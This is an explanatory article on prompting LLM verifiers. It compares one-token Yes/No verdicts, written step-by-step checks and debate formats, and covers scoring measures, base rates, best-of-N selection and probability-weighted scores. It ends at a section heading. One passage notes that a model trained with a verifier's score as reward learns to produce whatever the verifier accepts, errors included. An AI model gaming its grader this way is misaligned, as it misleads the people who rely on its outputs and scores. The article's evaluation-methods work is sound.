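# Prompting LLM verifiers: one-token verdicts, chain-of-thought checks and debate compared

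## What an LLM verifier does and three ways to prompt one

An LLM verifier is a large language model that decides whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. The proposed answer, often a full worked solution, is called the candidate, and the decision is called the verdict. The verdict is usually Yes or No for a single candidate, and A or B for a choice between two. A verifier that chooses between answers, or rules on a dispute about one, is called a judge.

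Anyone setting up a verifier has to decide what the model will read and write before it gives a verdict. The prompt can ask for a one-word verdict immediately, ask the model to write out a check of the candidate first, or supply other models' criticism and defence of the candidate and ask for a ruling. Generating one word takes very little compute, while a debate can run to thousands of words, so the longer formats have to improve the verdicts enough to justify the extra compute.

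### What verifiers are for

The simplest use of an LLM verifier is grading. A program can compare a short answer with the official one, but it may mark a correct answer wrong because of its formatting. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem when they built *JudgeBench*, a test for judges made from exam and competition questions. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, grade the same solutions and discarded every case where the model and the program disagreed. For open-ended questions, a grading program is hard to write, so the choice is between a model and a human.

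In best-of-N selection, a generator model produces N candidates for one problem and the system returns the one that the verifier scores highest. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, usually ranked 100 candidates per problem. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400 and then began to fall, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Verifier mistakes also cause problems in a third use, where the verifier's score is the reward in reinforcement learning, because the model being trained learns to produce whatever the verifier accepts, including errors.

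Verifiers also check agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and act over many steps. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews judges that follow every step an agent takes. On a benchmark of 55 software development tasks, such a judge disagreed with the majority of human graders 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for a single model that saw only the final output. The first judge saw much more of the agent's work, so the gap is weak evidence about how to word a prompt.

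Debate is the oldest of these formats. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements to a human judge, who decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Language models could not yet argue this way, so the paper's one experiment had agents reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers on GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school maths word problems, and gained about as much accuracy as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have brought. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked a model that had not been specially trained as a verifier whether a proposed answer was true, and measured the probability it gave to "True". In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot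 Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) prompted chat models to judge the replies of other chat models. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another, though a preferred reply is not always correct.

### Why checking may be easier than solving

All these uses rest on the hope that a model can recognise a right answer more reliably than it can produce one. Some problems are plainly easier to check than to solve. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them together to check takes a moment. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this "verification asymmetry", and Irving and colleagues compare it to the distinction in complexity theory between P, problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, problems whose answers it can check quickly. Kadavath and colleagues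 found some support for the idea in language models. When their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, rated its own answers, those it rated more likely true than false were correct far more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

A worked solution to a word problem, however, is harder to check than a list of prime factors, because the verifier may have to reread the problem and redo the arithmetic, which is most of the work of solving it. Tan and colleagues built their benchmark on the suspicion that if a model cannot solve a question consistently, it should also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They collected pairs of answers from GPT-4o, one right and one wrong, and many strong models of 2024, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than chance at picking the right one. The test was probably hardest for GPT-4o, since the questions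 were chosen from those it had trouble with.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, each as both generator and verifier, and found that better solvers were generally better verifiers. The relation was roughly linear on problems of medium difficulty, but on easy problems extra solving ability added little. Errors by strong generators were harder to catch than errors by weak ones, so a verifier that works well now may let more errors through after the generator is upgraded.

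Seeing a candidate answer can even make a verifier less accurate. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary maths question that GPT-4 could solve on its own but graded wrongly because the answers in the prompt misled it.

### Tokens, probabilities and ways of comparing

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. If a prompt ends by asking whether an answer is correct, Yes or No, the model computes probabilities for "Yes" and "No" before either word appears. The probability of the verdict token, or verdict probability, can serve as a score or as a measure of confidence. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) treat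 a judge's output as a distribution over possible verdicts, of which the printed word is only the most likely.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. Because every token depends on the text before it, the steps can change the answer. They can help a lot with solving problems. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give final answers without intermediate steps, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. This doesn't show that steps help as much with checking. If a prompt asks for a verdict followed by an explanation, the explanation can't make the verdict more accurate, because the model writes it after the verdict.

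Verifiers also differ in how many candidates they see at once. A pointwise verifier gives a verdict or score to one candidate at a time, while a pairwise verifier picks the better of two. Comparing two candidates makes small differences easier to notice, but the number of pairs grows quadratically, so 100 candidates make 4,950 pairs. A pairwise verdict also doesn't show whether either answer is right, since the better of two wrong answers still wins. A model can perform differently on the two tasks. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", so that the model could no longer rely on comparing concrete options, its accuracy dropped sharply.

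Either kind of prompt may include a reference answer, a trusted or separately generated solution for the verifier to compare with the candidate. A reference answer makes the task much easier, so results with one are weak evidence of how well the verifier would do without it.

### Three prompts for one problem

A GSM8K problem used as an illustration in *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) lets us compare the formats. Tim cancels his $60-a-month cable package and gets Netflix for $10. He also gets Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off as a bundle. How much does he save?

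The candidate solution ignores the word "each". It calculates the bundle price as 80% of $10, or $8, adds $10 for Netflix to get $18, and gives Tim's saving as $42. The two bundled services cost $20 before the discount and $16 after it, so Tim saves 60 − (10 + 16) = $34. The solution reads well because the arithmetic after the first mistake is correct.

The first two prompts below paraphrase the wording of Zhang and colleagues. The third adapts the debate arrangement to a Yes or No question.

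| Format | Prompt that accompanies the problem and the $42 solution | What comes before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One-token verdict | Is this answer correct? Reply with Yes or No and nothing else. | No generated text |
| Reasoned verdict | Grade this solution as a maths teacher would, checking it step by step. On the last line, write whether the answer is correct, Yes or No. | The verifier's own written check |
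| Debate | One model has defended this solution and another has attacked it. Read both arguments, then decide whether the answer is correct, Yes or No. | Arguments from the other models, and any reasoning the judge adds |

With the first prompt, the model has to account for the word "each" within the computation that produces a single token. With the second, it can work through the bill in writing. The check that Zhang and colleagues print accepts the prices of cable and Netflix, marks the $8 bundle as wrong, recalculates it as $16, and carries the correction through to $26 and $34 before the final "No". They also gave the solution to a verifier that outputs only a score, and it rated the wrong answer 0.999 out of 1. The example shows the kind of error a written check can catch, but a single example chosen to make a point cannot establish how often such checks help.

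With the third prompt, other models do part of the search for errors. A critic that notices "each" can direct the judge to the one word that matters. The judge still has to decide whether the critic is right, perhaps against a fluent defence of the $8 bundle. A critic may also work without a defender. In the literature, "debate" can also mean that several models of equal standing answer the question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The main prompt in *When Debate Helps* (2026) works this way. Each model writes a short note on the most important agreement or disagreement before its final answer, and a judge decides only if the vote is tied.

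### What the prompt does not settle

The wording of a prompt determines the visible output, but the model may also reason before replying. Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they generate a chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before the visible reply. In that mode, a model given the first prompt in the table may work through the whole cable bill in hidden tokens and then print only "No", so its one-token verdict is in effect a reasoned one. A model with its reasoning mode off will still write out a check if the prompt asks for one.

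So "verdict only" means different things in different experiments. With GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which have no hidden reasoning stage, it meant that no reasoning came before the verdict. With a newer model, it depends on the setting. Some models let users turn reasoning off, as Zhou and colleagues did by using the non-thinking mode of Qwen3, a family of open models. Anyone who wants a true one-token verdict needs to turn reasoning off, where the model permits it, and record the setting along with the prompt. The output token count is a useful check, because several hundred tokens for a one-word reply suggest hidden reasoning, which takes time and usually costs money.

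A prompted verifier is a general-purpose model with instructions, whereas a trained verifier has had additional training on candidates with known labels. The older kind of trained verifier is a classifier that returns only a number, so the three prompts do not apply to it. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models to generate "Yes" or "No", either at once or after a written check, so their output looks just like that of a prompted verifier. Their trained verifiers did better than a prompted judge built on a more capable model. The check that reached $34 came from a trained verifier, so it is not evidence that the same prompt would get the same result from a model without that additional training.

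Cobbe and colleagues labeled a solution correct whenever its final answer was right, so the training data included some solutions with faulty reasoning as good examples.

### Benchmarks for verifiers

Much of the evidence on these formats comes from a few benchmarks. Several were designed for reward models, which are trained to score replies for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Only some of their labels record whether a reply is correct; others record which reply people preferred, whether a reply followed its instructions, or whether a refusal was appropriate.

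- RewardBench, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with one preferred and one rejected reply.
- RewardBench 2 is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts in six domains; Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, mostly offer one right reply among four, so that guessing scores 25%.
- JudgeBench consists of 350 pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with exactly one objectively correct answer in each pair.
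- LLMBar tests whether a judge prefers the reply that follows the instruction, sometimes over a rival that looks better on the surface.
- HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise invented or unsupported content in answers, dialogue and summaries.
- PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, covers both correctness and human preference; *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced it with 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses, and compared its scores with the results of actual RLHF training.

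## How to score a verifier

To compare two prompts, we run each one on candidates with known labels and count four outcomes. The verifier can accept a correct candidate (a true positive, TP) or reject it (a false negative, FN). It can also accept an incorrect one (a false positive, FP) or reject it (a true negative, TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
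|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all candidates | Share of verdicts that are right |
| False acceptance rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of wrong candidates that pass |
| False rejection rate | FN / (FN + TP) | Share of right candidates that fail |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of accepted candidates that are right |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of right candidates that pass |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
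| Macro-F1 | Mean of the F1 for "right" and the F1 for "wrong" | F1 with both classes counted equally |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of recall and TN / (TN + FP) | Accuracy with both classes counted equally |

"Positive" here means the candidate is correct. Papers about finding mistakes or rule violations often treat an error as the positive class, which changes precision, recall and F1 but not accuracy, macro-F1 or balanced accuracy.

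### Base rates

Several of these measures depend heavily on how many candidates in the test set are wrong. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected step-by-step solutions from PaLM 2, a Google model. For most of their tasks, they picked 255 solutions with a wrong final answer and 45 with a right one, to give their annotators plenty of mistakes to mark. A verifier that always replies "wrong" can't tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it has 85% accuracy on this set. Its precision for the class "wrong" is 0.85 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.85 / 1.85 = 0.919. Its F1 for the class "right" is 0. Weighting the two by class size gives 0.85 × 0.919 = 0.78, and many of the model and prompt combinations that Tyen and colleagues tested scored lower than that. Macro-F1 (0.46) and balanced accuracy (50%, the same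 as guessing) show this verifier's failure much more clearly.

Base rates also matter once a verifier is in use. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) pooled the verdicts of eight LLM judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A judge drawn at random accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Suppose these rates stay fixed while the judge grades 1,000 answers from an easy problem set and 1,000 from a hard one.

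| | Easy set, 90% right | Hard set, 20% right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 838 of 900 | 186 of 200 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 51 of 100 | 406 of 800 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 5.7% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy | 88.7% | 58.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 71.2% | 71.2% |

With the same judge, an accepted answer is almost certainly right on the easy set but probably wrong on the hard set. Iyengar shows that if a system picks at random among the accepted answers, its success rate can't exceed the judge's precision on that problem, however many answers we sample. With these error rates, that limit is 31.5% for a problem that the generator solves 20% of the time.

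The error rates can also vary. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Iyengar found that the judges' acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers varied with the difficulty of the question. Both rates are therefore worth measuring again on the kind of problem the verifier will check.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing a judge by balanced accuracy, because it doesn't change with the base rate as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. The paper compares two judges on 1,000 replies, of which 8.3% break a safety rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the acceptable replies, while judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, mostly because acceptable replies are common. A scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75. In a simulation with 100,000 scenarios,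 choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that best ranked a group of models 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

Balanced accuracy treats false acceptances and false rejections as equally bad. That suits a judge used to compare pass rates, but in reinforcement learning a false acceptance may do far more harm than a false rejection. A report should give both error rates so that readers can weight the errors to suit their own use.

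The pass rate itself needs care when an LLM verifier does the grading. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out, the share of answers that an imperfect judge accepts is a biased estimate of the share that are right. If t is the true share, the measured share is

recall × t + false acceptance rate × (1 − t).

With the MATH-500 rates above, a model that is right 50% of the time appears to score 72%, and one that is right 60% of the time appears to score 76%, so a ten-point difference shrinks to about four. If we know the two rates from a human-labeled sample, we can solve the formula for t. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one such sample for several models without a good reason, since a judge may make different errors on different models' answers.

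### Scoring probabilities

A verifier that returns a probability gives more information than one that returns only Yes or No. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives standard definitions of three measures for such scores. Let p be the verifier's probability that a candidate is right, and let y be 1 if the candidate is right and 0 if it is wrong.

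- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random right candidate scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.
- The Brier score is the average of (p − y)². Lower is better, and a verifier that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25.
- Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts candidates into bins by p (often ten). In each bin it takes the gap between the average p and the share of candidates that are right, then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of candidates in each bin.

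For example, if the candidates in one bin have an average score of 0.95 and 80% of them are right, the gap is 0.15. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily. The wrong $42 cable solution, which a trained verifier scored 0.999, would contribute almost the maximum of 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a verifier can have an excellent AUROC even if its probabilities are badly inflated. Conversely, on the set where 85% of solutions are wrong, a verifier that gives every candidate 0.15 has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5.

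Some papers score confidence in the verdict instead of the probability that the candidate is right. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies JEV, a commercial judge that returns only a verdict and label probabilities. The paper's AUROC measures how well low confidence identifies the judge's errors, so it isn't comparable with one that measures how well a verifier ranks candidates.

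### Why a good classifier can be a poor selector

Classification accuracy depends on where we put the threshold between Yes and No. Best-of-N accuracy, the share of problems on which the top-scoring candidate is right, depends on how the verifier ranks the candidates for each problem. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time on half the problems (the easy ones) and 10% of the time on the other half (the hard ones). Verifier A gives every right candidate 0.4 and every wrong one 0.3. Verifier B gives every candidate 0.9 on easy problems and 0.1 on hard ones.

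| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a threshold of 0.5 | 50% | 90% |
| ECE | 0.45 | 0 |
| AUROC over all candidates | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| AUROC within each problem | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Best-of-10 accuracy | 83% | 50% |

Verifier B looks excellent as a classifier but is no better than a random pick for best-of-N. Verifier A looks useless at its original threshold but classifies perfectly at a threshold of 0.35. Its best-of-10 accuracy is 83% only because some hard problems have no correct answer among the ten candidates.

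This also happens with real verifiers, but to a lesser degree. Iyengar tested an LLM verifier on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and found an AUROC of 0.79 across all candidate patches but 0.75 among patches for the same issue. The verifier tended to give higher scores on issues that the coding agent solved more often, which inflated the pooled figure.

As N grows, the result depends more on the highest scores, so a verifier with a good overall AUROC can still fail if it gives a few wrong answers top scores. In Iyengar's tests on MATH-500, picking the answer scored highest by Weaver, a method that combines many weak verifiers, gave 86% to 93% accuracy, while selecting by LLM judges' accept or reject verdicts gave about 81%. On GPQA, picking by Weaver's score gave only about 43% accuracy, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

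A single best-of-N run can be noisy because it depends on which candidates we happened to draw. *V-STaR* (2024) removes some of that noise by averaging over every possible subset. Sort a pool of N candidates by score, best first, number them from 0 to N − 1, and let α(i) be 1 if candidate i is right and 0 otherwise. Writing C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r items from n, best-of-k accuracy is

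[C(N − 1, k − 1) × α(0) + C(N − 2, k − 1) × α(1) + … + C(k − 1, k − 1) × α(N − k)] / C(N, k).

Each term counts the subsets in which that candidate has the highest score. The formula assumes no two scores are equal, so it doesn't work directly for Yes or No verdicts, which produce many ties. We can break ties at random and average the results. It also helps to report the accuracy of a random pick and the share of problems with at least one right candidate, which is the highest accuracy a verifier can reach.

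A verifier that has to accept or reject needs a threshold chosen on separate data. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) used 100 valid solutions outside the test set to choose the threshold, with a target of rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university maths competition. With 16 votes on each whole solution, no usable threshold met the target, because at least two valid solutions had received all 16 votes for rejection. The resulting rule rejected none of the 58 wrong solutions in the test. A second method had the model propose specific errors and vote on each one. It rejected 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones.

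Even a sensible threshold can reduce the number of problems solved if there is no other attempt to use when the verifier rejects one. When Iyengar applied a threshold of 0.5 to a single attempt at each software issue, the share solved fell from 32.5% to 25.1%.

### Making the comparison fair

Both prompts should judge the same candidate answers, because a prompt that grades a stronger generator's answers may look worse for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Iyengar compared wrong answers from two Llama models on MATH-500 and found that, for 16 of 19 reward models, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often. The difference disappeared when the threshold was reset so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed.

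The kind of wrong candidate used in the test matters as well. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) compared ways of choosing a verifier for statements about videos. On false statements that deny an event, the setup chosen for that task scored 81.88%, while the setup chosen for spotting false statements closely matched to the true ones scored 55.82%. A test with just one kind of error could easily lead us to choose the wrong verifier for the other.

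A pairwise judge should see every pair in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,120 pairs and counted how often the judge's preference changed when the order was reversed. The rate was 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs, which repeating the same order would reveal.

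A strict scoring rule gives credit only when the judge picks the right answer in both answer orders. A judge that always picks A then scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%, so these results aren't comparable with single-order accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. Another option is to average the verdict probabilities over the two orders. Either method doubles the number of calls, and the prompts being compared need the same scoring rule.

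Comparing verifiers at equal compute can reverse a result. On GPQA, Iyengar found that taking the majority of nine judge calls per answer, rather than one call, raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points when the number of answers stayed the same. At equal total budgets, always making nine calls did worse on average than always making one, because the extra calls left less of the budget for new answers. A fair test of a long reasoned verdict should therefore compare it with a shorter prompt that uses the same total compute, with the savings going to more candidate answers or repeated verdicts.

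Iyengar estimates the compute for a generated sample as the number of model parameters times the number of output tokens. For a one-token verdict, that would leave out most of the compute, since the model still has to process the problem and the whole candidate. A comparison of verifiers should also include input tokens, hidden reasoning tokens and waiting time. Li, Miao and colleagues measured fees and response times in separate timed runs because cost logging had slowed their main experiment.

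It is best to decide before the test how to score outputs that contain no readable verdict. Dropping them from the accuracy figure would favour a prompt that often fails to produce a verdict on difficult candidates. Li, Miao and colleagues counted such outputs as errors and didn't rerun a prompt to get a better answer. They computed probability measures from valid outputs only and reported how many there were.

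Comparing two prompts on the same items also requires a paired confidence interval. You get one by subtracting one prompt's result from the other's on each item, then resampling the items many times to see how much the average difference varies. Li, Miao and colleagues used 2,000 resamples and kept all the answers to a question together, since errors on the same question are rarely independent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also recommends stating which source of variation an interval covers. Resampling the questions, for instance, doesn't show how much the verdicts would change in another run.

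The last step is to check the benchmark's labels. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for items on which stronger models were more likely to disagree with the official answer. Their method flagged 5% of the items it scored overall, but 14% of the knowledge questions in JudgeBench and 32% of the hard chat questions in RM-Bench, which tests whether style distracts a judge from content. If every flagged JudgeBench label were wrong, a perfect verifier would score only 86% on those knowledge questions.

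The errors came from mechanical labeling rules, mistakes copied from older datasets, and questions with no single best answer. A strong model judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. That model could make the same mistakes as the models under test, so the flags are best used as a list for people to check. Li, Miao and colleagues had people review labels disputed by either of the two main judges, without showing the reviewers which judge had given which verdict. Reviewing only the labels one judge disputed would have favoured that judge.

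### VerifyBench and the form of the input

Changing a verifier's input can matter as much as changing its instructions. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,989 questions in maths, physics, chemistry and biology. (An unrelated 2025 benchmark for reward systems has the same name.) Each question came with a reference answer and a response from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and human experts decided whether the two agreed. The verifier was given either the full response, averaging 4,553 tokens, or only the final answer extracted from it. Its output was limited to either 8 tokens or about 4,000.

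With the 4,000-token limit, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a small trained verifier that writes out its reasoning, had a recall of 93.98% on extracted answers and 86.36% on full responses. It wrongly rejected more than twice as many right answers on full responses, possibly because they contain many second thoughts and intermediate results. xVerify-9B-C, a trained verifier that gives its verdict directly, was slightly more accurate on full responses (90.96%) than on extracted answers (89.07%) with the 8-token limit. So neither input is better for every verifier, and comparing two prompts isn't a clean test of the verdict format if they show different parts of the response.

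The output limit affected some models more severely. Qwen3-14B produced no valid verdicts in 8 tokens because the limit cut it off before it reached one, so its zero in that test doesn't measure its ability to check an answer. With 4,000 tokens and the full response, it reached 91.11% accuracy, the highest overall in that setting.

Averages also hid large differences between subjects. With full responses and 8 output tokens, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was 91.28% accurate in physics and 54.62% in biology. Because every verifier could see a reference answer, these scores mostly measure how well a verifier can tell whether two answers match.

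## Asking for a one-token verdict and reading its probability

To get a one-token verdict, we end the prompt exactly where the verdict should begin, so that the model's next token is the verdict. This takes four steps:

1. Give the model the problem, the candidate and a question with a fixed set of labels, such as "Is this answer correct? Reply with Yes or No and nothing else."
2. Turn off reasoning mode and use the model's usual chat format, so that the reply starts with the label.
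3. Limit the output to one token. An open model doesn't need to generate even that, because a single forward pass (one run of the network over the prompt) produces a number for every possible next token.
4. Read the probabilities of the allowed labels at that position.

*UniJev* (2026) tests general-purpose models with a prompt that gives the question and the options, asks for one label and no explanation, and ends with "Answer:".

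Software usually reports log probabilities, so a value of −0.05 means a probability of e^−0.05, or about 0.95. Hosted models often return log probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or for none. If "No" is missing from the list, we know only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one shown.

### Yes and No as a score

The simplest score is the probability of "Yes" given everything in the prompt:

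p(Yes | problem, candidate, instruction)

Some probability always goes to other tokens, such as the first word of a sentence. The normalised score removes them:

p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

This ratio depends only on the gap between the logits for Yes and No, the raw numbers the model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities. If z(t) is the logit for token t, the normalised score equals 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(Yes) − z(No)))), and the rest of the vocabulary cancels out.

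The raw and normalised scores can rank candidates differently. If one candidate gets 0.60 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "No", and another gets 0.70 and 0.30, the second has the higher raw score but the first has the higher normalised score (0.92 against 0.70). The total probability of the two labels is also worth recording. When it is low, the model was likely to write something else, and the normalised score compares two unlikely replies.

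Suppose a verifier checks two solutions to the cable problem, the wrong one that ends in $42 and the right one that ends in $34.

| | $42 solution | $34 solution |
|---|---|---|
| p(Yes) | 0.539 | 0.931 |
| p(No) | 0.441 | 0.049 |
| Other tokens | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Printed verdict | Yes | Yes |
| Normalised score | 0.55 | 0.95 |

The printed verdicts are the same, so a system that uses only the text has to pick at random and will be right half the time. The probabilities rank the $34 solution first, and a threshold of 0.8 would also reject the $42 one, but neither helps if the probabilities are wrong.

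### Scores on a graded scale

A verifier can also choose from several ordered levels. Instead of keeping only the most likely level, we multiply each level by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected score:

expected score = Σ p(level) × value of level

Suppose a verifier scores two candidates from 1 to 5. For the first, it assigns probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 to scores of 3, 4 and 5. For the second, it assigns 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 3.8 and 4.3. The Yes or No score uses the same calculation, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0.

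The expectation discards the shape of the distribution. On a 20-point scale, an expected score of 10.5 could come from a verifier that puts nearly all its probability on 10 and 11, or from one that puts half on 1 and half on 20. A system that passes doubtful cases to a person may benefit from treating these differently.

Numbers as labels can also cause a problem that letters avoid. A model may write 10 as two tokens, the first of which is then the same as the token for 1.

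### LLM-as-a-Verifier

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used expected scores to compare the work of AI agents. The researchers gave the verifier two trajectories, which are records of what an agent did on a task. They prompted it to analyze each one carefully, then give A and B separate scores on a 20-point scale, using letters as the score tokens.

The model writes its analysis first, then A's score, then B's. In one case study, the analysis came from the model's reasoning mode. The probabilities for both scores depend on the analysis, and B's also depend on A's score. The experiment tests how to read a verdict after reasoning, so it doesn't show how well a verifier does without reasoning.

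For a task x and a trajectory τ, the score is

R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) × Σ Σ Σ p(v | x, c, τ) × φ(v)

The three sums run over C criteria, K repeated evaluations and G score tokens. c is a criterion, v is a score token and φ(v) is its numerical value. The formula computes the expected score for each criterion in each evaluation, then averages these scores.

Kwok and colleagues ran their main tests on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long tasks that agents carry out in a command line. The verifier was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gives the probabilities of up to 20 tokens at each position. A judge that kept only the most likely score gave both trajectories the same score in about 27% of comparisons, while the expected scores never tied.

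Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the successful trajectory scored higher than the failed one, rose with each of three changes:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 20 score tokens | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 to 16 repeated evaluations | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From one criterion to three | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

These gains overlap, so they can't be added together. The 77.5% in the first row appears to come from 16 repeats already.

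A scale with one score token (G = 1) probably means counting only the most likely token, but this is unclear because the paper describes G both as the number of levels and as the number of token probabilities extracted. The paper attributes the gain from finer scores to a better signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average score gap between right and wrong trajectories divided by the gap's standard deviation. But that ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, this would add less than one point of accuracy, so something else, perhaps fewer ties, must explain most of the 4.4-point gain.

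Repeated evaluation helps because the model writes a new analysis each time, and averaging reduces the effect of random errors in any one analysis. Averaging can't correct an error that appears in every run. When the verdict is the only token the model writes, it computes nearly the same probabilities on every call, so repeating the prompt should add very little.

The three criteria were whether the agent met all the task's requirements, whether the output had the expected format, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. Splitting the question into these criteria prevents one conspicuous feature from determining the whole score.

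One case study shows the difference between reading methods especially clearly. An agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. In one trajectory, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In the other, it compared outputs from two different versions of the database, and its query failed the hidden test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the two trajectories as a pair 100 times.

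| Reading method | Right one higher | Tie | Wrong one higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking the 88 ties at random would give the judge that kept only the most likely score about 56 correct choices, so using the expected score still does better. But the expected score also turns some ties into errors, and the judge that kept only the most likely score never ranked the wrong trajectory higher. A system that can ask for a second opinion after a tie might do better with that judge.

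To choose among many candidates, Kwok and colleagues rescale R to run from 0 to 1 and convert each pair of scores into a preference, 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))). Even the largest possible gap gives a preference of only 0.73, so the preference is useful for adding up results but isn't the chance that A is right. To save comparisons, they run a short tournament. Each candidate first appears once in position A and once in position B, and the leaders of that round are then compared with all the other candidates. With 20 candidates per task and nine leaders, the tournament reached 67.1% accuracy with 9,630 comparisons, while comparing every pair reached 67.4% with 13,111.

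With all three improvements, using the verifier to choose among five GPT-5.5 attempts per task raised success on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%. On pairs of robot videos, the same verifier model was right 70.8% of the time with discrete scores, 81.5% with expected scores from a single run, and 87.4% with expected scores averaged over eight runs.

#### When the model hides its probabilities

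GPT-5.5 and some other frontier models don't reveal token probabilities. Kwok and colleagues get around this by using two models. GPT-5.5 first writes an analysis of both trajectories and gives each a score from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reads the task, the trajectories and that analysis. The probabilities it assigns to the possible scores determine the final result.

With one evaluation, the two-model method was 80.1% accurate, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own scores. With 16, the accuracies were 81.2% and 79.1%. But the test counts a pair as correct only if the successful trajectory scores strictly higher, and GPT-5.5's scores tied on 10.9% of pairs with one evaluation and 5.0% with 16. Breaking those ties at random would raise GPT-5.5's accuracy to about 80.4% and 81.6%, which is as good as the two-model method. That method is a sensible way to avoid ties, but these results don't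 show that it adds information about which trajectory is right.

Whether the expected score beats the most likely score more generally depends partly on how far reasoning narrows the score distribution. Wang and colleagues tested this narrowing directly.

### Decision models

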